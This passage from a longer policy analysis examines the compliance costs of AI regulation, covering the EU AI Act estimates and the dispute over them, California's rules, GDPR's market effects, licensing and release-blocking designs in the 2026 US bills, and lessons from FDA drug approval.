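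Suppose a rule covers 100 products, and each product's developer spends $300,000 on compliance, including $100,000 it would have spent anyway. Developers spend $30m in total, but the rule adds only $20m. If five of the products are dangerous, $1m of the added spending goes to making those five safe, and the $19m spent on the harmless products is a false-alarm cost. The $19m may still be worth paying, because nobody knew in advance which five products were dangerous. Cost studies often deduct what firms would have spent anyway, but they rarely separate spending on harmless systems from spending on dangerous ones.

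### Fixed costs

Some duties cost about the same whatever the size of the firm. A duty that costs $2m a year takes 0.02 per cent of the revenue of a company with $10bn in sales and 20 per cent of the revenue of a company with $10m. If both would otherwise keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, the large company loses 0.2 per cent of its profit and the small one ends the year with a $1m loss. At that margin, the duty wipes out the profit of any firm with revenue of $20m or less.

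Few compliance costs are entirely fixed, and lawmakers often exempt small firms, so small firms do not always bear the heaviest burden for their size. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate by Francesco Trebbi and Miao Ben Zhang that the average American firm spends 1.34 per cent of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. Trebbi and Zhang found that the share peaks at workplaces with about 500 employees, which are too big for many exemptions but too small to spread the cost as widely as the largest firms do. A German study found a heavier burden on smaller firms. According to the science news service idw, federal rules cost smaller machinery makers about 3 per cent of turnover, roughly what such firms spend on research and development. But the study looked closely at only three companies, and a foundation belonging to the industry's association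 commissioned it.

### What Brussels expected

The European Commission paid for an estimate of compliance costs before it proposed the AI Act in 2021. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimates the cost of the requirements planned for "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants or marking students. The team, from the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, broke each requirement into tasks, took the time for each task from standard German government tables, and multiplied it by typical wages. They then checked the results with industry and other experts.

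For a system that cost €170,000 to develop, meeting all the requirements would cost an estimated €29,277, or about 17 per cent of the development cost. Of this, €10,733 was for making the system robust and accurate and €7,764 was for human oversight. The rest was for training data, records and information for users. Ordinary business practice and experience were expected to reduce the total by about 36 per cent by 2025.

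The Commission deducted more, reasoning that a competent developer makes its product accurate anyway and that customers bear most of the cost of human oversight. That left the developer with a cost of about €10,000, or €6,000 to €7,000 after deducting other work that firms already do. This cost is fixed for each system. By the Commission's figures, it would take about 4 per cent of the yearly value added of an average small or medium-sized firm, about 9 per cent for a firm with fewer than ten employees, and less than 0.01 per cent for a large one.

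The dearer item is a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. Renda and colleagues estimated that a firm without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and certify a first product, and then €71,400 a year to maintain it. Most of the yearly cost is the salary of one full-time employee. For smaller firms, they treated about half of most set-up and audit costs as fixed and assumed that the rest grows with the number of staff:

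first-year cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (staff / 100)

The estimated fixed cost is about €167,000 to €236,000, and the estimated variable cost is about €97,000 to €166,000. The formula gives the following results for a firm with one product and no quality system.

| Staff | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
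| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €2,600–4,000 |

The ten-person firm pays more than six times as much per employee as the 100-person firm. This ratio depends on one expert's figures for a firm of 100 and on the assumption that half the cost is fixed, so it is uncertain. Renda and colleagues also left out the fees of external lawyers, who charged €250 to €1,600 an hour, and the sales a firm loses while it waits for certification. Small firms rely more on outside lawyers, so leaving out these fees probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. But a small firm's product may be simpler, and a firm that buys a certified system from someone else can avoid much of the work.

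Some firms told the researchers that they might avoid high-risk products. A firm that does this spends nothing on compliance, which lowers the total in a cost study even though the public may lose a useful product. The measured cost of a rule could therefore be low even if the rule drove out every entrant.

### The dispute over €400,000

Benjamin Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) soon attracted more attention with a much larger estimate. It claimed that the Act would cost the European economy €31bn over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 per cent. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, which Haataja and Bryson call "a high-profile US lobbyist" in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act*. His press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, added that a small business with a turnover of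 €10m would face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40 per cent of its profits.

Mueller based these figures on the Commission's study. CEPS, the think tank that led the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that he had probably applied the 17 per cent cost to all AI investment, although the study assumed that only a tenth of systems would be high-risk. He also made no deduction for what firms do anyway. The study's figures for Europe from 2021 to 2025, including certification, add up to about €4.4bn, a seventh of Mueller's total. Mueller had counted whole sectors such as education and finance as high-risk, but CEPS replied that the Act covers only particular uses within them, such as software that decides who gets a university place.

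CEPS's objection to the €400,000 figure is weaker. It suggests that Mueller added the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance, but the study does the same sum and gives €401,450 as the most a 100-person firm without a quality system would pay in the first year. Mueller's mistake was to apply this figure to a smaller firm. Tech Monitor reports that he meant a business with up to 50 employees or €10m in turnover, and the study's highest figure for 50 employees is €319,000. If the firm's profit were €1m, as Mueller's percentage implies, compliance would take 22 to 32 per cent of it in the first year and about 7 per cent in later years, which is less than he said but still a heavy burden.

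The Commission rejected the figure for a different reason. Its staff say in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that counting the quality system would be "misleading", because most companies that make AI systems already have one. When the Commission made a similar argument to Tech Monitor, Mueller answered that if it were true, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place". A Commission spokesperson replied that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on companies' good will.

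Mueller's answer is good up to a point. A law adds both cost and safety mainly at firms that would not have taken the precautions anyway. The more firms an estimate assumes already take them, the lower the law's cost and benefit both appear. Critics of a law tend to combine a high estimate of its cost with a low estimate of its benefit, while its defenders do the reverse. A fair comparison would use the same assumption about existing practice for both.

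Later estimates of the cost still varied widely. Intellera's *An analysis of the cost of compliance with the AI Act* (2022) modelled a small firm in several ways. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform reports that one approach gave €301,200, or €229,444 if the firm used shared services at Europe's publicly supported digital innovation hubs. Another approach, which scaled the cost to the value of the AI market, gave about €4m. Because changing the method multiplied the estimate by about 13, these figures reflect the choice of method more than the law itself.

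Some requirements may also be impossible to meet. The Commission's draft required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) object in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that no real dataset can meet this standard, because privacy law and paywalls keep some information out and data go out of date. They warn that a duty to use perfect data could stop firms from investing, and would rather make developers liable for the harm they cause. The final Act requires data to be error-free and complete only as far as possible, which removes most of the objection. But a small firm must still find out how much effort is enough, and will probably have to pay a lawyer for advice.

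### California's hours and a think tank's billions

The California estimates concern rules from the state's privacy agency on automated decisions about matters such as loans, housing and jobs. Businesses would have to tell people when software makes such a decision and let them opt out. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* (Rinehart, 2025) describes the state's official impact assessment, prepared by economists at a Berkeley consultancy and California State University. They assumed programmers would need 240 to 360 hours to make the changes. At $91.14 an hour, this comes to $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year. The economists said the figures came from their "own understanding" of how much the rules would change, informed by industry experts' estimates for related duties.

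Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, points out that the assessment assumes businesses will use their own staff, when many small ones will have to hire contractors. At the market rate he found for web engineers, $395 an hour, the same work would cost $94,800 to $142,200. The rate is only a rough guide because it comes from a website where users report what contractors charge, but his reasoning is sound. A large firm with idle programmers and a small firm with none may need the same number of hours and pay very different prices for them.

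Rinehart's statewide totals are much less reliable. He says that, on the official figures, the rules on automated decisions would cost $18bn to $28bn over ten years, but the official figures he quotes, $835m in the first year and $125m to $250m in each later year, add up to only $2bn to $3bn. His preferred total, which assumes that all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law must comply, is $31bn to $49bn. Even if each paid $32,810 in the first year and 30 per cent of that in each later year, the total would be about $6bn. His estimates for the state's risk assessment rule also seem to be about ten times too high.

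Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours compliance would take. Two gave much higher figures than the state did, which he takes as a sign that governments underestimate costs. This is weak evidence, because the chatbots had no records of what firms had spent. He has better evidence that official estimates can be too low or too high. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 estimates of paperwork and found one that was too low by as much as $270m and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

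### Frontier developers

The rules on automated decisions affect thousands of ordinary businesses. Far fewer firms train frontier models, and there are few estimates of their compliance costs. One comes from a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden's executive order. Developers of the largest models would have had to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department expected at most 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 333 hours each. At the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers, that would be about $33,500 a year per company.

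Three industry groups said the 5,000-hour estimate was far too low. Peko Wan, who runs a company that helps shops take cryptocurrency payments, put the yearly cost at $570,000 to $815,500. The rule would not obviously have applied to Wan's company, and Rinehart does not explain how Wan reached the figure. Even Wan's upper figure is small compared with the cost of training the models. O'Keefe and Frazier say that a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $100m in 2023. Wan's upper figure would be about 0.8 per cent of that, and the department's about 0.03 per cent.

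The table compares the American estimates with the revenue of a small firm and with $500m, the revenue threshold in the California and New York frontier AI laws.

| First-year cost | Share of $10m revenue | Share of $500m revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California automated decisions, own staff: $21,874–32,810 | 0.2–0.3 per cent | under 0.01 per cent |
| California automated decisions, contractors: $94,800–142,200 | 0.9–1.4 per cent | 0.02–0.03 per cent |
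| Federal frontier reporting, official hours: about $33,500 | 0.3 per cent | under 0.01 per cent |
| Federal frontier reporting, Wan's highest figure: $815,500 | 8.2 per cent | 0.2 per cent |

Such reporting duties would hardly stop a company that can afford a $100m training run. The estimates exclude extra safety tests, better security or a postponed release, which could cost much more. But they suggest that the complaint about small firms is a stronger objection to broad rules for AI products than to reporting rules for frontier models.

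### What happened after GDPR

All of these figures are forecasts. The closest guide to observed effects is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018 and covers almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data. Survey estimates of what firms spent on it vary widely. Renda and colleagues list one survey in which 18 per cent of small businesses spent more than €50,000, and another, from a company that sells privacy software, in which 74 per cent of small and medium-sized firms spent more than $100,000. Studies of the law's market effects are more useful because they do not depend on firms' own reports.

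*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, a 2018 working paper by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. It found that the number of EU deals fell by about 18 per cent relative to US deals, and that the effect was stronger for young firms. The comparison removes worldwide swings in investment, but if an investor moved a deal from Berlin to Boston, the EU lost one and the United States gained one, so the gap overstates the loss to Europe. The study also covered only the first months, when uncertainty about the law was greatest.

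Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave and halved the number of new ones entering. Few people used most of the apps that left, so the more serious loss was probably the new apps that never appeared, some of which would have become popular. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that in the long run the law reduced the benefit to app users by about a third. O'Keefe and Frazier cite this as an example of a cost that compliance budgets leave out. But the model does not include the value of better privacy. If an app left because it could no longer sell its users' locations without consent, the law may have prevented harm in that case rather than responded to a false alarm.

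In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after GDPR took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration rose by 17 per cent, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018 these changes had disappeared overall but persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

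In that market, small suppliers suffered from their customers' nervousness as well as their own legal bills. A website that feared a fine could feel safer with Google than with a little-known firm. The same could happen in AI if hospitals or banks decided that only a large developer's paperwork would satisfy a regulator. An exemption would then not help an entrant much and might hurt it, since a cautious customer may prefer a supplier that has had to meet the full rules.

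GDPR is a better guide to the AI Act's rules for high-risk products than to frontier laws. Like the high-risk rules, it covers many small firms in many industries. It also restricts how firms earn money from data, whereas a frontier transparency law mostly requires documentation. A law that covers a few dozen wealthy developers is therefore unlikely to drive out a third of AI products.

### Delay and relief

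The EU responded to complaints about cost with the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to its digital laws. The part on AI has been in force since 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that it postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

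Industry had pressed hardest for relief on those products. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), the head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, argued in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* that makers of machinery and medical devices already meet costly safety rules and that there is "no evidence of harm to warrant tight oversight". The point about existing rules is strong, because a second certificate for the same machine adds cost and perhaps very little safety. The lack of recorded harm is weaker evidence, since the existing rules may be preventing it.

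A delay is a crude way to help small firms because it gives the same extra months to a ten-person company and a multinational, and the multinational saves more in total if it has more products. A firm that had already built its quality system gains almost nothing and loses the advantage it would have had over less prepared rivals. Meanwhile, job applicants, students, patients and others whom the software judges lose protection. On the CEPS figures, a 50-person firm that avoids 16 months of maintenance saves about €95,000. If its hiring software wrongly rejects 100 applicants during that time, the required tests would have prevented those rejections, and each applicant loses €1,000 in wages, then the applicants together lose €100,000, which is more than the firm saves.

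Targeted relief costs the public less. PYMNTS's *Not Just for Big Tech* lists what the AI Act offers smaller companies, including free sandboxes, simpler forms for technical documents, lower certification fees and help from national authorities. These companies must still meet the core requirements. Audits and outside reviews make up a little over a quarter of the 50-person firm's first-year bill, so halving those fees would save only about 14 per cent. The shared services in Intellera's estimate would save the firm about 24 per cent without changing the safety requirements.

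Exempting small firms outright would save them more, but it has the same weakness as the revenue floors in the American frontier laws, because a small firm's product can still affect many people. For example, ten programmers can write software that sorts millions of job applications.

Colorado made a bigger change in 2026, when it repealed and replaced its 2024 AI Act. The Act required businesses to guard against discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, and to assess the impact of their systems. Rinehart had argued that laws like Colorado's would cost at least as much as California's estimates, which come to about $29,000 to $40,000 per business in the first year for a risk assessment and an opt-out system together. Repeal most helps businesses that had not yet spent this money. The effect on the public depends on which duties a new law keeps. A borrower can challenge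 a refusal that the bank must explain, but a bank that must test its software before using it may find a fault that affects thousands of borrowers who would never have thought to complain.

### Waiting until AI can do the paperwork

O'Keefe and Frazier, who write for the Institute for Law & AI and place themselves on opposite sides of the debate about AI regulation, expect AI systems to take over much of the work of compliance, such as running safety tests, watching for incidents and filing reports. They therefore suggest that a legislature could pass a law now with an "automatability trigger", a clause that brings the law's duties into force only when AI can do most of that work cheaply.

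Their sample law would punish anyone who exported certain model weights without authorisation. It would cover models that cost more than $10m to train and that could make an untrained person 50 per cent more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halve the cost of doing so. Human experts now do much of the work of testing for this ability, which large developers can afford more easily than small ones. The law would start one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1 per cent each. Every affected firm would have to be able to buy the test on fair terms for no more than $10,000 per model, and the test would have to produce a summary that was easy to check.

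The trigger appeals to entrants because it would cap the price of testing their models. Unlike a revenue floor, it would also keep small firms' models covered by the law. At $10,000, the test would cost at most 0.1 per cent of what the developer had spent on training. O'Keefe and Frazier also hope that a law waiting to take effect would encourage companies to build the test.

But the trigger sets a very high standard. Error rates of 1 per cent correspond to a d′ of about 4.7, far better than the tests in the 1,000-model example. Such a test would cut the expected loss in that example to about $40bn. Until one was available, though, the authority would block nothing, and society would lose more than three times as much as it would with a test whose d′ was 2. The price cap could cause a similar delay, because an excellent test that cost $11,000 would not trigger the law, even if it was worth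 far more.

The Secretary might also be unable to show that a test met the standard. To be 95 per cent confident that a test misses no more than 1 per cent of dangerous models, an official would need to try it on about 300 dangerous models and have it catch every one. Nobody has 300 models that are known to help people make pathogens, and building them would create the danger that the law is meant to prevent. O'Keefe and Frazier mention the related risk that someone could use the automated test to train a model to be better at designing pathogens.

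They accept that a trigger could start a law too late if dangerous abilities arrive before cheap compliance does. Developers whom the law would restrict would also have a reason not to speed up the test. A latest start date would limit both problems. Under the Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus, for example, the high-risk duties would have begun when supporting standards were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates.

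Automation would not prevent all the harm from a false alarm either. O'Keefe and Frazier note that AI cannot shorten a compulsory six-month wait before release. A cheap test also would not compensate a developer who could not publish the weights of a harmless model because it failed the test. The trigger is therefore best suited to duties that are mostly paperwork and guard against moderate harm, where a year's delay does little damage. For severe dangers, the subsidy O'Keefe and Frazier suggest for smaller developers seems better. If 100 small developers each needed a $300,000 evaluation, the government could pay for all of them for $30m and start the law at once.

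## Licensing and the power to block a release

A developer that has run its tests and filed its reports can normally release a model when it likes. Under pre-release approval, an authority decides first, or at least has the chance to intervene. This can keep a dangerous model from being released, but a false alarm can also delay or block a safe one, which is a much greater burden than extra paperwork. People often call all such schemes "licensing", but they differ in what happens when the evidence is unclear or the authority runs out of time. Those differences largely determine whether false alarms or missed dangers are more common.

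### From application to appeal

The developer first works out whether the law covers its model, usually from training compute, revenue or spending on AI. It then gives testers access to the model and to its own test results. The testers, who may be government scientists or private inspectors, look for abilities such as planning a biological attack or breaking into computer networks. The authority compares the results with a safety standard and allows the release, refuses it or attaches conditions, such as limiting access to vetted customers. A developer that disagrees can usually ask for a hearing and then go to court.

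The burden of proof settles unclear cases like the water-plant one, where the testers disagree. Whether an order takes effect before the court rules matters almost as much. If it takes effect at once, a harmless model stays off the market while the judges consider the appeal, but if the authority has to win in court first, the public is exposed to a dangerous model until it does.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, sets out one such procedure. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days, and the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too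 imminent to allow it. A final order would require a written finding, last 90 days and be renewable only with a new finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. It could then appeal to the federal courts in Washington. Violations would cost up to $10m each per day.

The bill sets almost the same harm thresholds as the California and New York laws, and requires a "foreseeable, material risk" of reaching them. It doesn't specify how likely the harm must be, but the expected-cost rule can show what "material" ought to mean. If the harm were $1bn in damage, the minimum under the bill, and an order cost society $250m, the order would be justified only if the model were more than 20 per cent likely to be dangerous. For a $200bn disaster, a probability of a little over 0.1 per cent would be enough. A single legal standard will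 therefore be too strict for one case or too loose for the other.

Developers with revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private inspector that the government licenses. An inspector that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. A start-up with a model of the same size but little revenue would have no such inspector. The Secretary could also suspend the start-up's model, but would be less likely to learn of a reason to do so.

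### Permission, notice and the power to block

If training requires a licence, a developer needs permission before it starts a large training run. A developer that needs a licence only for release can train the model without permission but must get it before offering the model to the public. A notice period requires the developer to tell the authority, and perhaps give it access to the model, a fixed time before release. If the authority instead has a power to block, the developer needs no permission, but the authority can stop a release or suspend a model already on the market.

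| Design | If the authority does nothing | False alarms | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to train | Training never starts | Likely to be most common, since there is no model to test | Fewest; also prevents theft of the model and misuse inside the company |
| Licence to release | The model stays off the market | Common if reviews are slow or the standard is strict | Few among public releases, but no protection before then |
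| Notice period | The release goes ahead | A short delay for every model | Fewer, if someone finds the danger and can act on it |
| Power to block | The release goes ahead | Few, mostly from mistaken orders | Most common, since nobody has to examine the model first |

A regulator that licenses training has to rely on predictors of danger, such as the planned amount of compute, which do a poor job of separating dangerous models from harmless ones. The case for licensing training is that some harm can happen before release, for example if a thief copies the weights. A regulator that licenses release can test the finished model, so it can reduce false alarms and missed dangers at the same time.

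The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses a mixed design, in which evaluation before release is compulsory but carries no power to block. If the evaluator misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead. Such a scheme informs the government and gives defenders some time to prepare, but it would not stop a developer from releasing a model despite a bad result.

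The rule for missed deadlines can matter as much as the quality of the tests. In the earlier example, blocking a harmless model costs $2bn and releasing a dangerous one costs $200bn. Suppose the authority reviews only 600 of the 1,000 models on time. Of the other 400, about 396 are harmless and four are dangerous. Under a notice period they go on sale automatically, and the expected loss is $800bn. Under a licence they stay off the market, and if they never go on sale the loss is $792bn. But if the authority clears the backlog soon enough to save nine-tenths of the harmless models' value, and catches the four dangerous ones, the loss is only about $79bn. A licence is therefore easier to defend when the authority has enough staff to decide eventually, and a notice period is safer for the public only if the authority is quick.

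### The proposals of 2023

Sam Altman of OpenAI brought licensing to wide attention on 16 May 2023, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. The agency could withdraw the licence from a company that broke its safety standards. Altman also wanted audits by independent experts and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself onto other computers. He said the rules should not burden small start-ups working below the threshold.

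That July, Markus Anderljung and more than 20 co-authors, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce compliance, such as licensing. They thought a licence to release a model was the more obvious step, but that a licence to train one might be needed if it could do harm before its release. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, warning that it could slow innovation and help incumbents.

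In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an independent AI licensing body. Licensing would have covered sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and AI for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have had to test models before release, manage their risks and report incidents. The framework gave little detail on the issues that matter most for false alarms and missed dangers, including how long a review could take. Three years later, the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

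Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, any more than they can for a computer or a pen. He would regulate harmful uses instead of development. He also argued that licensing would concentrate power, because the few companies allowed to build the strongest models would have full use of them while everyone else got a restricted version or nothing. This concern about power is a serious objection to licences that cover only release, since a company can still use an unreleased model itself. It is less persuasive against rules that also cover internal use, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would.

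Neel Guha and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), raised more practical doubts. A licensing agency needs criteria that separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones, and they found no agreement on what these should be. It also needs expert staff, whom governments struggle to hire. If the agency has neither, applicants will pay for a review from which it learns very little, and incumbents can afford that more easily. In terms of the 1,000-model example, Guha and colleagues doubted that d′ was high enough to justify the cost. Better tests would resolve much of their objection, but Howard's concern about power would remain even with a perfect test.

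### American proposals in 2026

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary reviews of up to 30 days for new frontier models. Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft bill that Roll Call described. Under that draft, private inspectors would have monitored the largest developers. If an inspector found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block it.

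*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the draft, argues that the government should license private inspectors because the necessary tests don't exist yet. The lack of tests may be a good reason to pay many firms to invent them, but it makes blocking releases in the meantime hard to justify, because an inspector without a useful test cannot tell a judge which model to stop.

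Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the House referred to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill replaced the draft's court application with an order by the Secretary, which shifted the burden of waiting from the public to the developer. It also covers more entrants. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft covered only developers with more than $50m in revenue, while the July bill covers anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations. Obernolte's office says in a statement that tying coverage to AI spending lets "smaller innovators" avoid needless red tape. This is true of the audits, but the emergency orders could apply to a company of any size.

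Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the majority leader, discussed letting the government block unsafe models, and companies could have challenged a decision in federal court, according to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). The senators also considered letting the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, Reuters reports in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would have put part of the burden of proof on developers, even if the government had to defend a block in court.

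The main dispute was over who would run the tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. The laboratories have secret knowledge of weapons that private inspectors lack, which should make their tests better at separating dangerous models from harmless ones. But they could delay releases if many developers applied at once.

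The talks had stalled by 29 September. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz as saying that any committee vote on amendments would have to wait until after the November election. By 9 October, Cantwell had her own framework. That day, Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law must override state laws to avoid a costly patchwork. Senator Mark Warner separately proposed giving the government access to models 45 days before release.

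Anthropic circulated its own draft AI safety bill in October. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reports that the government could block a launch that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1bn in damage. According to Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge for the block, and the risk would have to be imminent. Neely credits the company with proposing a test that a court can enforce, but warns that a regulated company tends to propose standards it can meet.

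Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. A requirement to go to court first protects developers from hasty orders, but it works poorly when a danger is only days away. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

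Two stronger proposals followed. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office presented the SAFE AI Act on 19 November as a minimum standard that states could exceed (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The next day, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared both with a revised FRONTIER Act and counted these three as the serious bills under consideration.

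| Proposal | Control over release | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Voluntary review of up to 30 days | Administration now in effect requires approval, according to Hashim and colleagues |
| FRONTIER Act | Power to block; private inspectors | Revised by Trahan; Obernolte not formally a sponsor of the new version |
| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune talks | Power to block, with a challenge in court | Stalled before the election |
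| Warner's bill | Government access 45 days before release | Not among the three serious bills |
| Cantwell's framework | Cantwell has called for tests by national laboratories | Not among the three serious bills |
| SAFE AI Act | Tests by government staff inside companies; power to block | Discussion draft; the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Licence to release; private inspectors | Just introduced |

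The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards, and testers would examine them before internal use as well as public release. Most of the Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. During those 18 months, the Secretary could block models but would have little of the evidence needed to decide well when to do so.

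None of these bills is law, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. For now, developers deal with the executive branch. A review that is voluntary on paper can become a condition of release if a company fears the consequences of refusing, especially after the government suspended two Anthropic models in June. Neither the executive order nor the White House accord of 29 September is a statute, so a later administration could drop both without a vote. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the current approach. A statute would benefit developers by giving them a known standard and a right of appeal.

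### What happened when drugs needed approval

The best-studied system of pre-release approval is for medicines. From 1938, an American company had to apply to the FDA before selling a new drug, but the application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected or extended the period. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60-day period. Late in 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected about 10,000 children worldwide.

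Congress responded with the 1962 drug amendments. Companies now needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a new drug, even if the agency had raised no objection, and they had to prove that the drug was effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman studied the results in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). The number of new chemical compounds on the American market fell from about 42 a year in 1951–62 to about 16 a year in 1963–70. Peltzman used earlier trends in demand to estimate how many drugs would have appeared without the amendments, and prescription sales to estimate what they would have been worth. He found little sign that the law had kept out many useless drugs, and concluded that consumers had lost about as much as they would from a 5 to 10 per cent tax on medicines.

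Peltzman's critics questioned both halves of the calculation. Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins challenged his method in a 1975 comment. One weakness is that sales are a poor measure of whether a drug works, because patients often recover anyway and doctors credit the pill. A government review of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 supports this criticism. By 1984 reviewers had classed almost a third of the products (1,051 of 3,443) as ineffective. Many were minor products or combinations of older drugs, so the share of spending wasted on them may have been much smaller.

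The fall in new drugs also had other causes. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not adopt the same rules. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and about threefold in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened anyway, the amendments roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. That is a large effect, but much smaller than the American figures alone suggest. It also includes the effect of requiring proof that drugs work, so the comparison can't show how much of the increase came from replacing a notice period with a licence.

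From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted review deadlines in return. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew had led to the loss of at most about 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. More staff seem to have reduced the harm from false alarms without a matching rise in missed dangers, but deadline pressure can increase missed dangers. An AI authority with a fixed review period would need enough testers to finish comfortably within it.

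### How strict a test should be

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat asked how strict the FDA should be. Approving a drug that does not work exposes patients to side effects without helping them, which corresponds to a missed danger. Rejecting a drug that works leaves patients with their disease, which corresponds to a false alarm. Standard trials allow a 2.5 per cent chance of approving an ineffective drug, whatever the disease. Isakov and colleagues instead used data on the harm each disease does to find the trial size and error rate that would be expected to harm patients least.

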